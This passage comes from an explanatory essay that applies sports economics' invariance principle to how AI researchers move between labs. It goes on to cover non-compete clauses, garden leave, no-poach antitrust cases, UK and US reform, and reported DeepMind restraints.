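The large club's incentive to improve falls by a third, and the small club's falls by half because it now receives part of the large club's ticket revenue, which shrinks when the small club wins more. Both clubs hire less talent, but the small club cuts back more, so the large club's share of wins rises to 62.5%.

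Which model fits better depends partly on where clubs find their players. Major League Baseball employs most of the best baseball players in the world, so a fixed supply of talent is a fair approximation. A football club in Spain can hire from Portugal or Argentina without weakening any Spanish rival. The way clubs bid also matters. *Bidding for talent in sport* (Burguet and Sákovics, 2018) models clubs that bid for several players at once and recovers Rottenberg's result when talent is scarce.

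Revenue sharing can improve competitive balance under other assumptions. *Back to Basics* presents three models in which gate sharing does so, including one in which clubs also earn post-season revenue that they do not share. Owners may also care more about winning than profit. An owner who spends every available dollar on players will use shared revenue to hire more of them, so a transfer from rich clubs to poor ones can spread talent more evenly.

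### Drafts, salary caps and luxury taxes

The weakest clubs usually choose first in a draft. The invariance principle predicts that a draft will reduce new players' pay, because each can negotiate with only one club. It also predicts that a draft will not change where players end up, because a small club that drafts a future star can sell him to a large one.

El-Hodiri and Quirk showed that the prediction changes if the league bans cash sales. Suppose one of two clubs has 70% of the talent, a fifth of all talent retires each year, and the draft gives each club a share of the new players equal to its rival's share of existing talent. The stronger club's share falls to 62% after one year, 57% after two and 54% after three. The league evens out faster when there are fewer clubs and players' careers are shorter. El-Hodiri and Quirk thought this equalizing effect justified exempting such a ban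 from competition law. But their model leaves out trades of one player for another, which clubs can use to get around the ban. In 2016 the Los Angeles Rams gave the Tennessee Titans six draft picks in exchange for the first pick in the NFL draft and two later picks.

A salary cap limits what a club may spend on its squad, so it can limit how much talent a rich club holds, whoever owns the rights to the players. Fort and Quirk considered it the most promising way to even out a league. Vanderbilt University's notes, however, include a strong form of the invariance principle, under which caps, drafts and revenue sharing only depress wages. In the invented league with a fixed supply of talent, a cap might hold the large club to 60% of wins. The price of talent would fall from $500,000 to $400,000 per point, which is what the small club would pay for its last point. The large club would still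 pay up to $600,000 for one more, so both clubs would profit from a secret deal, and the league would have to police the cap. Together, the clubs would also earn $1 million less, because some players would be at the club where they bring in less money.

A luxury tax lets a club exceed a payroll threshold if it pays the league a penalty. In this league, a 50% tax on the large club's extra spending would have the same effect on balance as the cap. At $400,000 per point, the large club would pay another $200,000 in tax for each point, so it would stop hiring at 60% of wins. Small clubs may also hire more talent if the league gives them the tax money.

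Davis and colleagues tested these measures in the four big North American leagues from 1967 to 2023. They compared each league before and after it adopted a rule, allowed for changes that affected all the leagues in the same year, and examined whether the effects depended on how much the clubs' home cities differed in population. They estimated that a salary cap combined with a salary floor (a minimum payroll) improves balance when the cities are fairly similar in size. Where the cities differed more, as in the NFL, NBA and NHL, the combination was associated with a worse Noll-Scully ratio.

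Baseball has the most similar markets of the four, so Davis and colleagues suggest that it would benefit from a cap and a floor. Baseball has never had either, so this is an extrapolation from other sports. The floor seems to matter more than the cap. When the researchers randomly reassigned the adoption dates 1,000 times, fewer than 4% of trials produced a link between the floor's effect and market size as strong as the real one. The result for the cap did not pass the same test.

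Luxury taxes were associated with worse balance in the NFL, NBA and NHL and had no clear effect in baseball. This is weak evidence against the taxes because the result failed the test with random dates. The NFL and NHL have also never had a luxury tax, so their figures, too, are extrapolations. Revenue sharing had little measurable effect except in baseball, where it was associated with a worse ratio. Szymanski and Kesenne predicted an effect in this direction, though the test covered pooled revenue rather than the gate sharing in their model.

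### Baseball before and after free agency

In 1975 the arbitrator Peter Seitz ruled that two pitchers who had played that season without signing contracts, Andy Messersmith and Dave McNally, were free to join any club. From 1976 players could become free agents after six years in the major leagues. If the owners had been right about the reserve clause, rich clubs would then have taken the best players and the league would have become less balanced. Gordon compared the Noll-Scully ratio over three periods:

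| Period | Rules | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1901–60 | Reserve clause | 2.36 |
| 1961–75 | Reserve clause, eight new clubs, and a draft from 1965 | 1.90 |
| 1976–2020 | Free agency after six years | 1.75 |

Baseball became more balanced, but most of the improvement came before free agency, and the change afterward is not statistically significant. Gordon attributes the earlier improvement mainly to clubs moving into new cities and to television money, part of which they shared. He also credits the arrival of Black and Latino players and, to a lesser extent, the draft. Clubs' success also became less lasting. The correlation between a club's record and its record five years later fell from about 0.3 before 1961 to close to zero after 1975.

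The owners' prediction clearly failed. Gordon also concludes that free agency changed who got the money but not how talent was distributed, as Rottenberg had predicted. His figures cannot establish that, because the ratio would have stayed the same if the Yankees and the Cleveland club had exchanged their entire squads. *The Coase Theorem and Player Movement in Major League Baseball* (Surdam, 2006) similarly criticises tests that rely on win-loss records, because they may not reveal whether the same clubs were winning before and after the change.

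Following individual players gives a more direct test. In their 1996 study, Hylan, Maureen Lage and Michael Treglia tracked every pitcher who played in the major leagues from 1961 to 1992. They estimated how likely a pitcher was to change clubs, given his performance, years of service, his club's winning record and the size of its city. If the invariance principle held, similar pitchers would have moved about as often whether they or the owners made the decision. Instead, long-serving pitchers moved less often after free agency began, and Hylan, Lage and Treglia rejected the principle.

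Movement fell among the players whose rights had changed, which makes free agency a plausible cause. Some of them may have stayed with their clubs because, like Puckett, they could now afford to turn down a better offer. But another rule may explain part of the fall. Since 1973, players with ten years in the major leagues, including the last five with the same club, have been able to veto a trade.

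In *Institutional change and invariance of behaviour in Major League Baseball* (1997), the same researchers, Hylan, Lage and Treglia, found a similar pattern among hitters from 1949 to 1992. They report that the draft did not affect how hitters moved, which is what Rottenberg's argument would predict, but that free agency did.

Maxcy (2002), in *Rethinking Restrictions on Player Mobility in Major League Baseball*, also rejects invariance, but for a different reason. Over about fifty years of player movement, he finds that productive players changed clubs more often when free agency operated with little interference, and that some measures of competitive balance improved. His result can be consistent with the one for pitchers, because long service is not the same as high productivity. Some evidence also suggests that big-city clubs' share of veteran all-stars grew after 1976. Free agency therefore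 seems to have changed where some experienced players worked without making the league as a whole less balanced.

### European football after the Bosman ruling

Until 1995, football clubs in much of Europe could demand a transfer fee for a player whose contract had ended. Jean-Marc Bosman, a Belgian midfielder, sued after his club, RFC Liège, blocked his move to Dunkerque in France when his contract ended in 1990. In December 1995 the European Court of Justice ruled that clubs could not demand a fee when an out-of-contract player from a European Union country moved to a club in another member state. It also struck down limits on how many players from other member states a club could field. In European competitions the limit had been three foreigners, plus two more who had played in the country for long enough.

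The invariance principle implies that abolishing the fees should not change where players play, because it transfers money from the old club to the player. Abolishing them also gives clubs a reason to offer longer contracts, since they can still charge for a player under contract. The principle does not cover the limits on foreigners, which had prevented some moves however much the buying club was willing to pay. Removing those limits should send more of the best players to the richest clubs.

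Ajax of Amsterdam won the Champions League, Europe's main club competition, in 1995. A year later Edgar Davids and Michael Reiziger left for AC Milan at the end of their contracts, and Ajax received no fee for either. Milan might have bought them under the old rules, but it would have had to leave out other foreign players to field them.

The list of European champions changed sharply at about this time. Six of the ten winners from 1986 to 1995 came from outside England, Germany, Italy and Spain: Steaua Bucharest, Porto, PSV Eindhoven, Red Star Belgrade, Marseille and Ajax. Of the 29 winners from 1997 to 2025, only Porto in 2004 and Paris Saint-Germain in 2025 came from outside those four countries. It looks as if invariance failed badly across Europe, although the end of the limits on foreign players would explain the change better than the end of the fees.

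Other changes favoured the big countries. English clubs were banned from European competition from 1985 to 1990, which made it easier for clubs from smaller countries to win in the earlier period. The Champions League began admitting more than one club from the strongest leagues in 1997, and soon admitted as many as four. Television income was growing fastest in the largest markets, so their clubs could have pulled ahead even without the ruling.

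## Whether the sports argument carries over to AI companies

Baseball suits the invariance principle better than most labour markets, because clubs could sell players' contracts for cash. Even so, several economists found that free agency changed where some players worked. AI companies differ from baseball clubs in ways that could make the principle fail more often. Adapted to researchers, Rottenberg's argument has four premises:

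1. An employer can sell or waive any restriction that keeps a researcher from leaving.
2. Bargaining over the sale costs little.
3. The move affects nobody except the researcher and the two employers.
4. Researchers choose between jobs by money.

If all four hold, each researcher ends up with the employer that gets the most value from her work. Mobility rules then change researchers' pay but not where they work.

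### Restrictions an employer can and cannot sell

If Ines, the hypothetical researcher at a frontier lab, leaves before her stock vests, her employer keeps it. A rival lab can make up her loss without her employer's consent, so the arrangement resembles a football transfer fee set in advance. If she would lose $2 million, a rival that expects to gain $5 million by hiring her will cover the loss, but a university may be unable to. Vesting should therefore have little influence on which frontier lab employs Ines, but it could stop her from leaving the frontier labs altogether.

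A non-compete clause is closer to baseball's reserve clause. *Optimal Regulation of Noncompete Contracts* (Shi, 2023) treats a non-compete as a property right over the worker's future employment, which the employer can sell to the worker or to her next employer. But the employer may refuse every offer. If a researcher knows the method behind her lab's next model, keeping her away from a rival for a year might be worth more to the lab than any sum the rival would pay.

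The US government sets the conditions of Ines's visa, so her employer cannot release her from them even if it is willing to let her go. A new employer has to sponsor her and cannot avoid this by paying the old one. In this respect the visa works like the former limits on foreign players in European football.

| Restriction | Who can lift it | What that takes | Moves it is most likely to prevent |
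|---|---|---|---|
| Unvested stock | The new employer | A grant that replaces the stock | To employers with little money |
| Non-compete clause | The old employer | A payment larger than its loss, including lost secrets | To direct rivals |
| H-1B visa | The US government | A new sponsor | To employers that cannot easily sponsor |
| No-poach agreement | The companies that made it | Their decision to drop or break it | Between those companies |

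### Knowledge that leaves with the researcher

When a pitcher changes clubs, his old club loses little besides his pitching, but a researcher who changes companies also takes what she has learned. In *Optimum Contracts for Research Personnel*, Pakes and Nitzan (1983) analysed a firm that hires a scientist knowing that the scientist could later use the results of the research to found or join a rival. In their model, the firm can offer pay that persuades the scientist to stay, and the scientist leaves only if the two firms would together earn more after the move than the original firm would earn by keeping the scientist.

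Suppose Ines's work is worth $10 million to her old firm and $12 million to a rival. Let K be the old firm's loss if its secrets reach the rival, and L the rival's gain from them. The old firm would pay up to $10 million + K to keep her, and the rival would pay up to $12 million + L to hire her. She moves if

12 + L > 10 + K, which is the same as K < L + 2.

| K | L | Most the old firm would pay | Most the rival would pay | Where Ines works |
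|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | $3 million | $13 million | $15 million | The rival |
| $8 million | $3 million | $18 million | $15 million | The old firm |

In either case, a non-compete clause does not change where Ines works. When K is $8 million, an old firm with a non-compete turns down the rival's best offer. Without the clause, the old firm has to pay Ines slightly more than $15 million, but she still stays. So the invariance principle does not fail simply because researchers carry secrets.

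K is likely to exceed L when two firms sell to the same customers, because some of the rival's gain then comes at the old firm's expense and tougher competition lowers prices for both. Frontier labs sell similar products, so they have good reason to keep their researchers from joining rival labs. Yet most of the researchers and advanced engineers who recently left Google DeepMind went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Either the secrets were worth less than this reasoning suggests, or DeepMind could not or would not pay enough to protect them.

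Protecting a secret becomes much more expensive when several people know it. Suppose Ines and a colleague both know the secret, and their firm would lose $8 million if the rival learned it. Without non-competes, the rival would pay $15 million for whichever of them it could get, so the firm would have to match that offer for both. It would be paying $5 million more than each one's work is worth, or $10 million in total, to avoid an $8 million loss, so it lets them go. With non-competes, the firm can keep both without matching the offer. It has no reason to sell, because the pair are worth $28 million to it, including the secret, and only $27 million to the rival.

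In this case the clause does determine where they work. Large training runs involve many people, so frontier labs are probably closer to this case than to a firm with one scientist and one secret.

### Bargaining without knowing the other side's price

Legal fees should rarely stop a deal over a leading AI researcher, because the sums at stake are so large. *Do Non-Compete Agreements Help or Hurt Workers?* (Gopal, Li and Rawling, 2025) suggests that top executives come closest to the conditions of the Coase theorem, since their lawyers can tailor buyout payments to the circumstances. The best-paid researchers are in a similar position.

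Missing information is a bigger obstacle. In Shi's model, the old employer does not know how much the worker is worth to the new one, so it sets a price for her release much as a monopolist would. Suppose losing Ines would cost her employer $1 million. Her employer thinks the rival is equally likely to gain $2 million, $6 million or $10 million from hiring her, after paying her salary.

| Price of release | Chance that the rival pays | Employer's expected profit |
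|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 100% | $1 million |
| $6 million | 67% | $3.3 million |
| $10 million | 33% | $3 million |

The employer asks for $6 million. If the rival would gain only $2 million from hiring Ines, it refuses, although both firms would have been better off at a price of $1.5 million. Without the non-compete, the rival would have outbid the old employer and hired her. Shi notes that firms with full information would always renegotiate, and the worker would end up in the more productive job. Frontier labs are unlikely to share that information, because a lab that explained why it needed Ines might reveal what it was building.

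Gopal and colleagues describe a similar problem between workers and their employers. An employer that cannot check a worker's outside offer assumes she is exaggerating it and so does not change her contract.

Evidence from other occupations suggests these obstacles matter. Shi found that 64% of executives at listed US companies had non-competes, which lasted 19 months on average. In the states that enforced them most strongly, a non-compete lowered an executive's chance of leaving in a given year by about 1.8 percentage points, from 8.5%. Executives with non-competes started on 13% higher pay, but their pay then grew about 1% a year more slowly.

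Gopal and colleagues used a national survey to follow Americans in their late twenties to early forties. They compared people who started a job under a non-compete with people who started a job in the same year and never signed a non-compete. Those with a non-compete stayed about 0.3 years longer. They earned 9.4% more within a year, but the gap shrank to about 5% after six years.

Both studies linked non-competes to changes in movement as well as pay, which is hard to reconcile with strict invariance. Neither study focused on AI researchers, so the evidence for AI is indirect. People who expect to stay in a job may also be more willing to sign non-competes, although Gopal and colleagues found no evidence that the two groups' wages or job changes followed different trends beforehand.

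### Costs and benefits to everyone else

If K and L are both $3 million, Ines's move leaves her and the two firms $2 million better off in total. Suppose her knowledge also helps the rival release a dangerous model sooner, at an expected cost to the public of $4 million. Neither firm counts that cost, so she still moves, and society as a whole is $2 million worse off.

The opposite error is also possible. When K is $8 million, Ines stays because she is worth $3 million more to her old firm. If she would have brought the rival a safety test worth $5 million to the public, society would have gained a net $2 million from her leaving.

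These outside effects do not change where Ines works, because the firms ignore them no matter who has the right to decide. Bargaining therefore does not necessarily send researchers where they will do the most good. Giving that right to a different party would not solve this problem, but subsidizing the useful move, or taxing or banning the harmful one, could.

Future employers are outsiders too, because a start-up that does not yet exist cannot take part when Ines and her lab negotiate her contract. Shi argues that workers and employers use non-competes to extract money from later employers, which makes it harder for new firms to enter. Shi estimated that the best limit on the length of executives' non-competes would be about six weeks, which is close to a ban. Shi's model accounts for employers' investment in workers' skills but not for the damage when secrets reach a rival, so the best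 limit for AI researchers could be longer.

### What researchers want besides money

Economists have long recognised that scientists care about more than pay. Lacetera and Zirulia include other rewards in their model of corporate research in *Individual Preferences, Organization and Competition in a Model of R&D Incentive Provision*. In AI, computing power can be one such reward, as it was in Google's offer to Anna Goldie.

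Such preferences are compatible with the invariance principle as long as researchers can afford to act on them under any rule. If Ines would give up $1 million a year to work on safety, a safety job is worth that much more to her. Unlike many baseball players under the reserve clause, a senior AI researcher who has earned several million dollars may be able to give up unvested stock or pay for her release from a non-compete. A junior colleague probably cannot, so mobility rules are more likely to determine where junior researchers work. Wealth also makes senior researchers harder to keep, because another large stock grant may matter less to them than the work.

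### How an AI industry differs from a league

A football club needs opponents. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained in *CD Tondela and Others* (2026), a case about Portuguese clubs, that competitions depend on having enough clubs and some balance between them. Clubs also share some revenue, and the risk of falling ticket sales discourages a club from becoming far too strong. AI companies don't need to keep their rivals viable, and one that pulls far ahead may attract even more customers. AI talent could therefore end up much less evenly spread than talent in a sports league, even if mobility rules made no difference.

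Computing power gives an AI company much the same advantage that a big home city gives a sports team. A researcher who cuts computing costs by 1% saves $50 million at a company that spends $5 billion a year on research computing, roughly what OpenAI spent in 2024, but only $1 million at one that spends $100 million. The larger company can therefore outbid the smaller one whatever the rules on mobility. However, its advantage shrinks if too many researchers have to share its chips, as some at Google have found.

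The best argument for applying Rottenberg's conclusion to AI may be that OpenAI and Anthropic have attracted many leading researchers even though both are based in California, which does not allow non-competes. Concentration does not depend on non-competes, although they may strengthen it elsewhere.

The supply of AI researchers can grow, whereas sports economists often treat the supply of top baseball players as fixed. Labs can recruit from universities or train people from other fields. A rule that lowers pay could discourage people from entering AI, while one that helps employers keep their staff might encourage those employers to train them. Evidence for the training effect is weak. Shi found only a mild link between non-competes and investment in intangible assets such as research, and Gopal and colleagues found no increase in formal training. Still, a mobility rule could change the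 number of researchers without changing each company's share of them.

### Why AI companies cannot make league rules together

North American sports leagues can hold drafts and cap team payrolls largely because they negotiate these rules with players' unions, and US courts shield such agreements from much of competition law. AI researchers have no comparable union, so if the leading labs agreed to cap salaries or take turns choosing new graduates, regulators would probably treat them as competitors conspiring against their workers. Competition law also complicates safety talks between the companies.

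Silicon Valley companies have tried a simpler form of coordination. While running Apple, Steve Jobs asked Eric Schmidt of Google to stop Google's recruiters from approaching Apple staff. Schmidt replied that the recruiter responsible would be fired "within the hour", according to emails quoted in slides by Gibson, an economist at Williams College.

In September 2010 the US government sued Apple, Google, Adobe, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over agreements not to approach one another's staff directly, according to a Justice Department press release. The companies had put one another on "do not call" lists for their recruiters. The agreements covered every kind of job and had no end date. Under the settlement, the companies promised for five years not to make any agreement that restricted competition for employees.

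Workers sued as well. Judge Lucy Koh rejected a $324.5 million settlement as too low, then in September 2015 approved one of $415 million from Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe. Roberts (2015) reported in *Tech workers will get average of $5,770 under final anti-poaching settlement* that the larger settlement covered about 64,466 people. Intuit, Pixar and the film company Lucasfilm had earlier paid $20 million.

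The agreements also provide a test of the invariance principle. Gibson (2024), in *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley*, used the timing of the government investigation to estimate that the agreements cut salaries at the companies involved by 5.6%. The Upjohn Institute's *Tech industry 'no-poach' agreements hurt worker pay and satisfaction* puts the loss at about $28,000 per affected worker over five years, and at least $3.1 billion in total. Rottenberg would have predicted the lower pay. But a preliminary version of the study (Gibson 2019) found that workers also changed jobs less, even though the agreements banned only cold calls and left workers free to apply. This does not necessarily mean that talent was distributed differently, since moves between the companies may have largely cancelled out.

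European regulators have become stricter too. In June 2025 the European Commission fined the food delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million for sharing sensitive information, dividing up national markets, and agreeing not to poach each other's employees. Debevoise's *First Ever European Commission Fine for No-Poach Cartel* (2025) describes the fine as the Commission's first for a no-poach agreement. Both companies admitted their part and settled.

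Taylor Wessing's *Two firsts for the EU Commission* (2025) notes that the conduct began after Delivery Hero bought a minority stake in Glovo and ended when it took full control in 2022. Some AI companies have also invested in competitors, as Google has in Anthropic, and the case shows that owning part of a rival does not make it lawful to agree not to hire its staff.

The Portuguese case tested whether a no-poach agreement could ever be lawful. In April 2020, while the football season was suspended because of Covid-19, clubs in the top two divisions agreed not to hire players who ended their contracts because of the pandemic. Portugal's competition authority ruled against them two years later, and the clubs appealed.

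On 30 April 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an agreement of this kind normally has the object of restricting competition, so a regulator does not have to prove that it caused harm. The court compared such agreements to competitors dividing up their sources of supply, and added that they weaken workers' bargaining power even when they do not set wages.

But the Court allowed for a possible exception, because each division still had ten rounds to play and rich clubs might have strengthened their own squads and weakened their opponents' mid-season. Keeping squads stable could therefore protect competition on the pitch. The Portuguese court must decide whether this takes the agreement out of the most serious category. If it does, the clubs could then justify any harm to competition by showing that the agreement was necessary and proportionate to a legitimate public aim.

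AI companies would struggle to use this exception. They have no season to finish, and the Court distinguished aims that promote competition from legitimate aims unrelated to it. A no-poach agreement meant to stop dangerous knowledge from spreading would probably have the second kind of aim. The companies could still seek a general exemption under EU law, but they would have to show, among other things, that consumers shared the benefits and that the restriction was indispensable.

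A no-poach agreement would be hard to justify while a company can protect itself in other ways. Slaughter and May's *Labour markets in the spotlight* (2026) gives the examples of requiring staff to repay training costs and using a lawful non-compete. The law firm adds that no-poach agreements could become easier to justify in Britain if it restricts non-competes.

### Whether the principle is too idealised to be useful

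The invariance principle is useful for working out why a rule changes where people work, even though none of its four premises fully holds for AI companies and a critic could reasonably call it too idealised to reveal much about them. If unvested stock keeps Ines from joining a public testing institute, the obstacle is the institute's lack of money, and a grant to replace her stock would remove it. If her visa stops her, paying her employer will achieve nothing, because only the government can change the visa's conditions. If she stays because her lab has far more computing power, changing mobility rules will have little effect.

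The principle is less helpful when two obstacles produce the same result. A non-compete might keep Ines from joining a rival because her employer has misjudged how much the rival would pay, or because her secrets are worth more to the employer than to the rival. A shorter non-compete would free her sooner in both cases, but the two firms combined would gain only in the first. Records of negotiated releases could help distinguish the cases, because an employer that is guessing what the rival would pay will sometimes sell a release, while one that values the exclusion above anything the rival can offer never will.

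## Non-compete clauses and garden leave

A Californian court would refuse to enforce a non-compete clause against a researcher, a court in Florida might have to enforce it for up to four years, and an English court would consider whether it was reasonable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have their headquarters in California. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so non-competes affect frontier research most directly in Britain.

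### How the restraints work

A non-compete takes effect after a job ends, and the former employer usually pays the researcher nothing while it lasts. Under garden leave, a researcher who resigns is told to spend her notice period at home on her normal salary. She is still an employee, so she cannot work for anyone else. An employer can use both in turn, so six months of garden leave followed by a six-month non-compete keeps a researcher from joining a competitor for a year.

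If Ines breaks either restraint, her employer can ask a court for an injunction, an order that stops her from working for the rival. Compensation is less useful because the employer would struggle to prove what her knowledge was worth to the rival. Because disputes can outlast the restraint, an early, temporary injunction often settles the matter in practice. Mary-Caroline Tillman, a London headhunter, left the recruitment firm Egon Zehnder in January 2017 with a six-month non-compete. In July 2019, two years after the clause had expired, the UK Supreme Court struck out two words and upheld the rest.

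Garden leave costs the employer a salary, while an unpaid non-compete costs it almost nothing. Suppose Ines earns $1 million a year, and her lab would lose $3 million if a rival learned its methods today, with that loss halving every six months as the methods go out of date. Six months of garden leave would cost the lab $500,000 and reduce the loss by $1.5 million. A second six months would reduce it by another $750,000, still more than her salary, but a third would save only $375,000, so the lab would release her after a year. Under an unpaid non-compete, it would have no reason to release her until a court required it to.

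France, Germany and Italy require employers to pay workers during a non-compete, according to the UK Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025). Britain considered the same requirement in 2020 and rejected it, and the National Law Review reports that the government is not reconsidering it.

### Why an unenforceable clause can still deter

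In English law a non-compete is unenforceable unless the employer can show that it is reasonable, but little stops an employer from writing an unreasonable one. The Department for Business and Trade worries that workers obey such clauses anyway. In a YouGov survey, about half of respondents thought their employer would probably enforce a non-compete. Testing one in court is risky because the loser generally pays the winner's legal costs.

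If each side's costs would be £200,000, a researcher who is 80% sure of winning has a one-in-five chance of paying both sides' costs, £400,000 in total, which is an expected cost of £80,000. A frontier lab can promise to cover that bill, but a start-up with five employees may prefer to hire somebody else. Even an unenforceable clause can therefore favour large employers.

Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2020), in *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts*, surveyed about 11,500 American workers. Those with non-competes were less likely to move to competitors, whether or not their state enforced the clauses. They received job offers about as often as other workers, but many gave the clause as a reason for turning down a competitor, and those who expected a lawsuit were more likely to cite it. These are survey correlations, so the clauses may not have caused the lower mobility. Few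 respondents had the money or legal advice of a senior AI researcher, though junior researchers are probably more like the respondents.

### American law

The United States has no national rule on non-competes for most workers, so state law decides.

| Place | Rule on non-competes | Position of a highly paid AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| California | Void, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business | Free to join a rival at once |
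| Washington State | Void below a pay threshold; void for everyone from 30 June 2027 | Can still be bound, normally for up to 18 months |
| Florida | Up to four years for well-paid staff | Courts must normally order compliance |
| United Kingdom | Enforceable if reasonable | Can be bound, rarely for more than 12 months |

California has refused to enforce non-competes since 1872. A law in force since January 2024 extends the ban to contracts signed anywhere, at any time, and lets workers sue employers that try to enforce them. But courts elsewhere don't have to follow California's law. Michael Hermalyn, an executive at the betting company DraftKings, lived in New Jersey and had a one-year non-compete under Massachusetts law. In 2024 he moved to California to work for a rival, Fanatics. A federal court in Massachusetts barred him from competing anywhere in the United States for a year, and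 an appeals court upheld the order that September, refusing to make an exception for California.

In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, adopted a rule that would have voided nearly all non-competes nationwide. A federal judge in Texas set the rule aside that August, before it took effect. The FTC dropped its appeal on 5 September 2025, which ended the rule. It opened a public inquiry into non-competes the same month, and has since pursued individual employers instead of a nationwide ban.

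Florida, by contrast, has made non-competes easier to enforce. Its CHOICE Act, in force since July 2025, covers employees who earn more than twice the average wage in the relevant county, as almost any frontier researcher would. Employers can impose a non-compete or garden leave of up to four years if they follow set procedures, such as telling employees in writing of their right to consult a lawyer. A court must then issue an injunction at the employer's request unless the employee produces strong evidence against it. Few frontier researchers work in Florida, so the Act has little effect on their field for now.

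Washington State matters more because Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters there. Its law protects workers from non-competes if they earn less than a threshold that rises each year and was about $123,000 in 2025. Most AI researchers at those companies earn more, so the law will not protect them until the full ban takes effect in 2027.

### Reform in Britain

The Department for Business and Trade estimates that about 5 million employees in Great Britain have a non-compete, typically lasting around six months. In 2023 the previous government promised to limit non-competes to three months, but it never introduced the limit. In November 2025 the department asked for views on several options for reform, whose effects on AI researchers would vary widely. The table shows how the options would affect a researcher at a large company who earns more than any likely salary threshold and has a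 valid 12-month non-compete.

| Option | Longest non-compete she could face |
|---|---|
| Three-month limit for everyone | 3 months |
| Three months at companies with more than 250 employees, six months at smaller ones | 3 months |
| Complete ban | None |
| Ban below a salary threshold | 12 months |
| Ban below a threshold, with a three-month limit above it | 3 months |

The option to vary the limit on non-competes by company size bears most directly on concentration, because start-ups could hire from large companies after three months but keep their own staff from joining competitors for six. The law would need to count a company's employees worldwide, though, or the small British office of a large American lab might qualify for the longer limit.

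In its February 2026 response to the *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts*, the Competition and Markets Authority backed banning the clauses for lower earners and limiting their length for everyone else. It thought a blanket ban would go too far because well-paid employees can negotiate better terms and afford some time without pay. It also thought the case for protecting secrets was stronger in senior jobs. These are good reasons to worry less about a DeepMind researcher's finances, but they do not help the start-up that wants to hire her. A few months' delay in filling a senior job may harm the start-up more than the same delay in filling a junior one.

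Koopman (2026), in *End the non-competes! Tech bosses warn 'unfair' rules are choking UK growth*, reported that British technology founders called on the government in late September 2026 to reform the rules on non-competes. On 9 October the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a conference in Manchester that non-competes had "gone too far" and promised legislation to stop them from hindering hiring by start-ups and growing firms. Ingham (2026), in *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely*, noted that he gave no scope or timetable. Some headlines announced a ban, which Burnham had not promised.

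Financial companies objected most strongly. Portfolio managers at some leading hedge funds have to wait between 18 months and two years before joining a rival, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds and banks oppose UK plan to restrict non-compete clauses*. Jiří Król of the Alternative Investment Management Association, a trade body for hedge funds, accused the government of "throwing the baby out with the bathwater" to help technology companies. TheCityUK, which represents large financial firms, opposed a single rule for all industries. Its members are mainly concerned about client relationships and trading strategies. AI labs have different concerns, so exempting finance could meet many of the members' objections without affecting AI researchers.

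The Budget at the end of October confirmed that legislation was coming but added little detail, as the headline of Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities* indicates. Ward-Brennan (2026) reported in *Consultancies vulnerable as government plots non-compete axe* that the government plans to publish the details early in 2027, and that they will probably cover workers but not partners who own a share of their firm. The effect on AI companies depends largely on whether the law reaches beyond employment contracts. The National Law Review points out that stock option schemes often contain their own restrictions, and the department asked whether its limits should apply to those too. If the limits do not apply, an AI company could move a non-compete from the contract to the stock plan.

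### The DeepMind restraints

In spring 2025, former DeepMind employees told Business Insider that the company was preventing some departing staff in Britain from joining rivals for six months or a year. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports that those affected included people working on the Gemini models, and that some senior researchers had a year of paid garden leave.

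Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote on X that DeepMind staff contacted him every week "in despair" about notice periods and non-competes. He called the restrictions an abuse of power, told staff not to sign such contracts, and wrote that "No American corporation should have that much power, especially in Europe". De Freitas was well placed to hear complaints, but he also had an interest because many of the people who wrote to him were asking for jobs.

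A Google spokesperson said that the contracts were in line with market standards and that the company used non-competes "selectively" to protect its legitimate interests. A one-year non-compete is not unusual at hedge funds, though it is twice the typical length for British employees. Most accounts, including Heise's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*, rely on the same Business Insider report. Nobody outside Google knows how many researchers have these terms or how often the company waives them.

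According to TechRepublic, some of the researchers were considering a move to California to escape their non-competes. Hermalyn's case suggests that moving might not free them immediately, because an English court could still enforce an English contract against someone who had left. The move would protect them in later jobs, since a Californian employer could not impose a non-compete of its own.

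### What a year out costs

One former DeepMind employee said to Business Insider, "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?" and added, "That's forever in AI". DeepMind's publication rules roughly indicate how quickly AI research loses its commercial value. Fortune reports that the company introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, to stop competitors from benefiting. If DeepMind thinks six months is long enough to protect a written result, garden leave beyond six months probably does less to protect particular secrets than to deprive rivals of the researcher's general skill.

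A researcher on garden leave keeps her salary and can read new papers, but she can't run large experiments or see unpublished results. Much of what she knows about her old lab's models will soon be obsolete. Her judgment about which ideas are worth trying should last longer, so a year away may set back a senior scientist less than an engineer whose value lies in knowing the current systems in detail.

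The delay hurts small employers more than large ones. A former Google employee said that start-ups developing AI models would not wait six months to a year for a hire, according to Xataka On's *Google DeepMind Has Made the Dream of Some Employees a Reality*. A start-up with enough money for 18 months would get only six months of work from someone who arrived 12 months into that period. A large lab that recruits two people a month from DeepMind would get nobody for the first year, but two a month after that, the same as without the restraint. Long restraints may therefore push departing researchers towards employers that can wait.

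Non-compete clauses may also deter people from joining DeepMind. According to Zeki Data, DeepMind's share of research hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell steeply between 2022 and 2026, and some recruits may have preferred employers with shorter restraints. No study has tested that explanation, and competitors' growth and higher pay could explain the fall just as well.

### Studies of mobility

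Economists and legal scholars have studied non-competes mostly by comparing American states, or the same state before and after it changed its law. Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, compared Silicon Valley with the technology companies along Route 128, a road around Boston. The two were rivals in the 1970s, but by the 1990s Silicon Valley was far ahead. Gilson argued that California's more open business culture, which other scholars had credited for this lead, depended on the law. Massachusetts enforced non-competes and California did not, so Californian engineers could change jobs freely and spread what they knew.

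Gilson's argument implies that a ban on non-compete clauses can concentrate an industry in one region while spreading its knowledge among more companies there. But the two regions he compared differ in many other ways, including their universities and the products their companies make, and he did not estimate how much of the gap between them the law explained.

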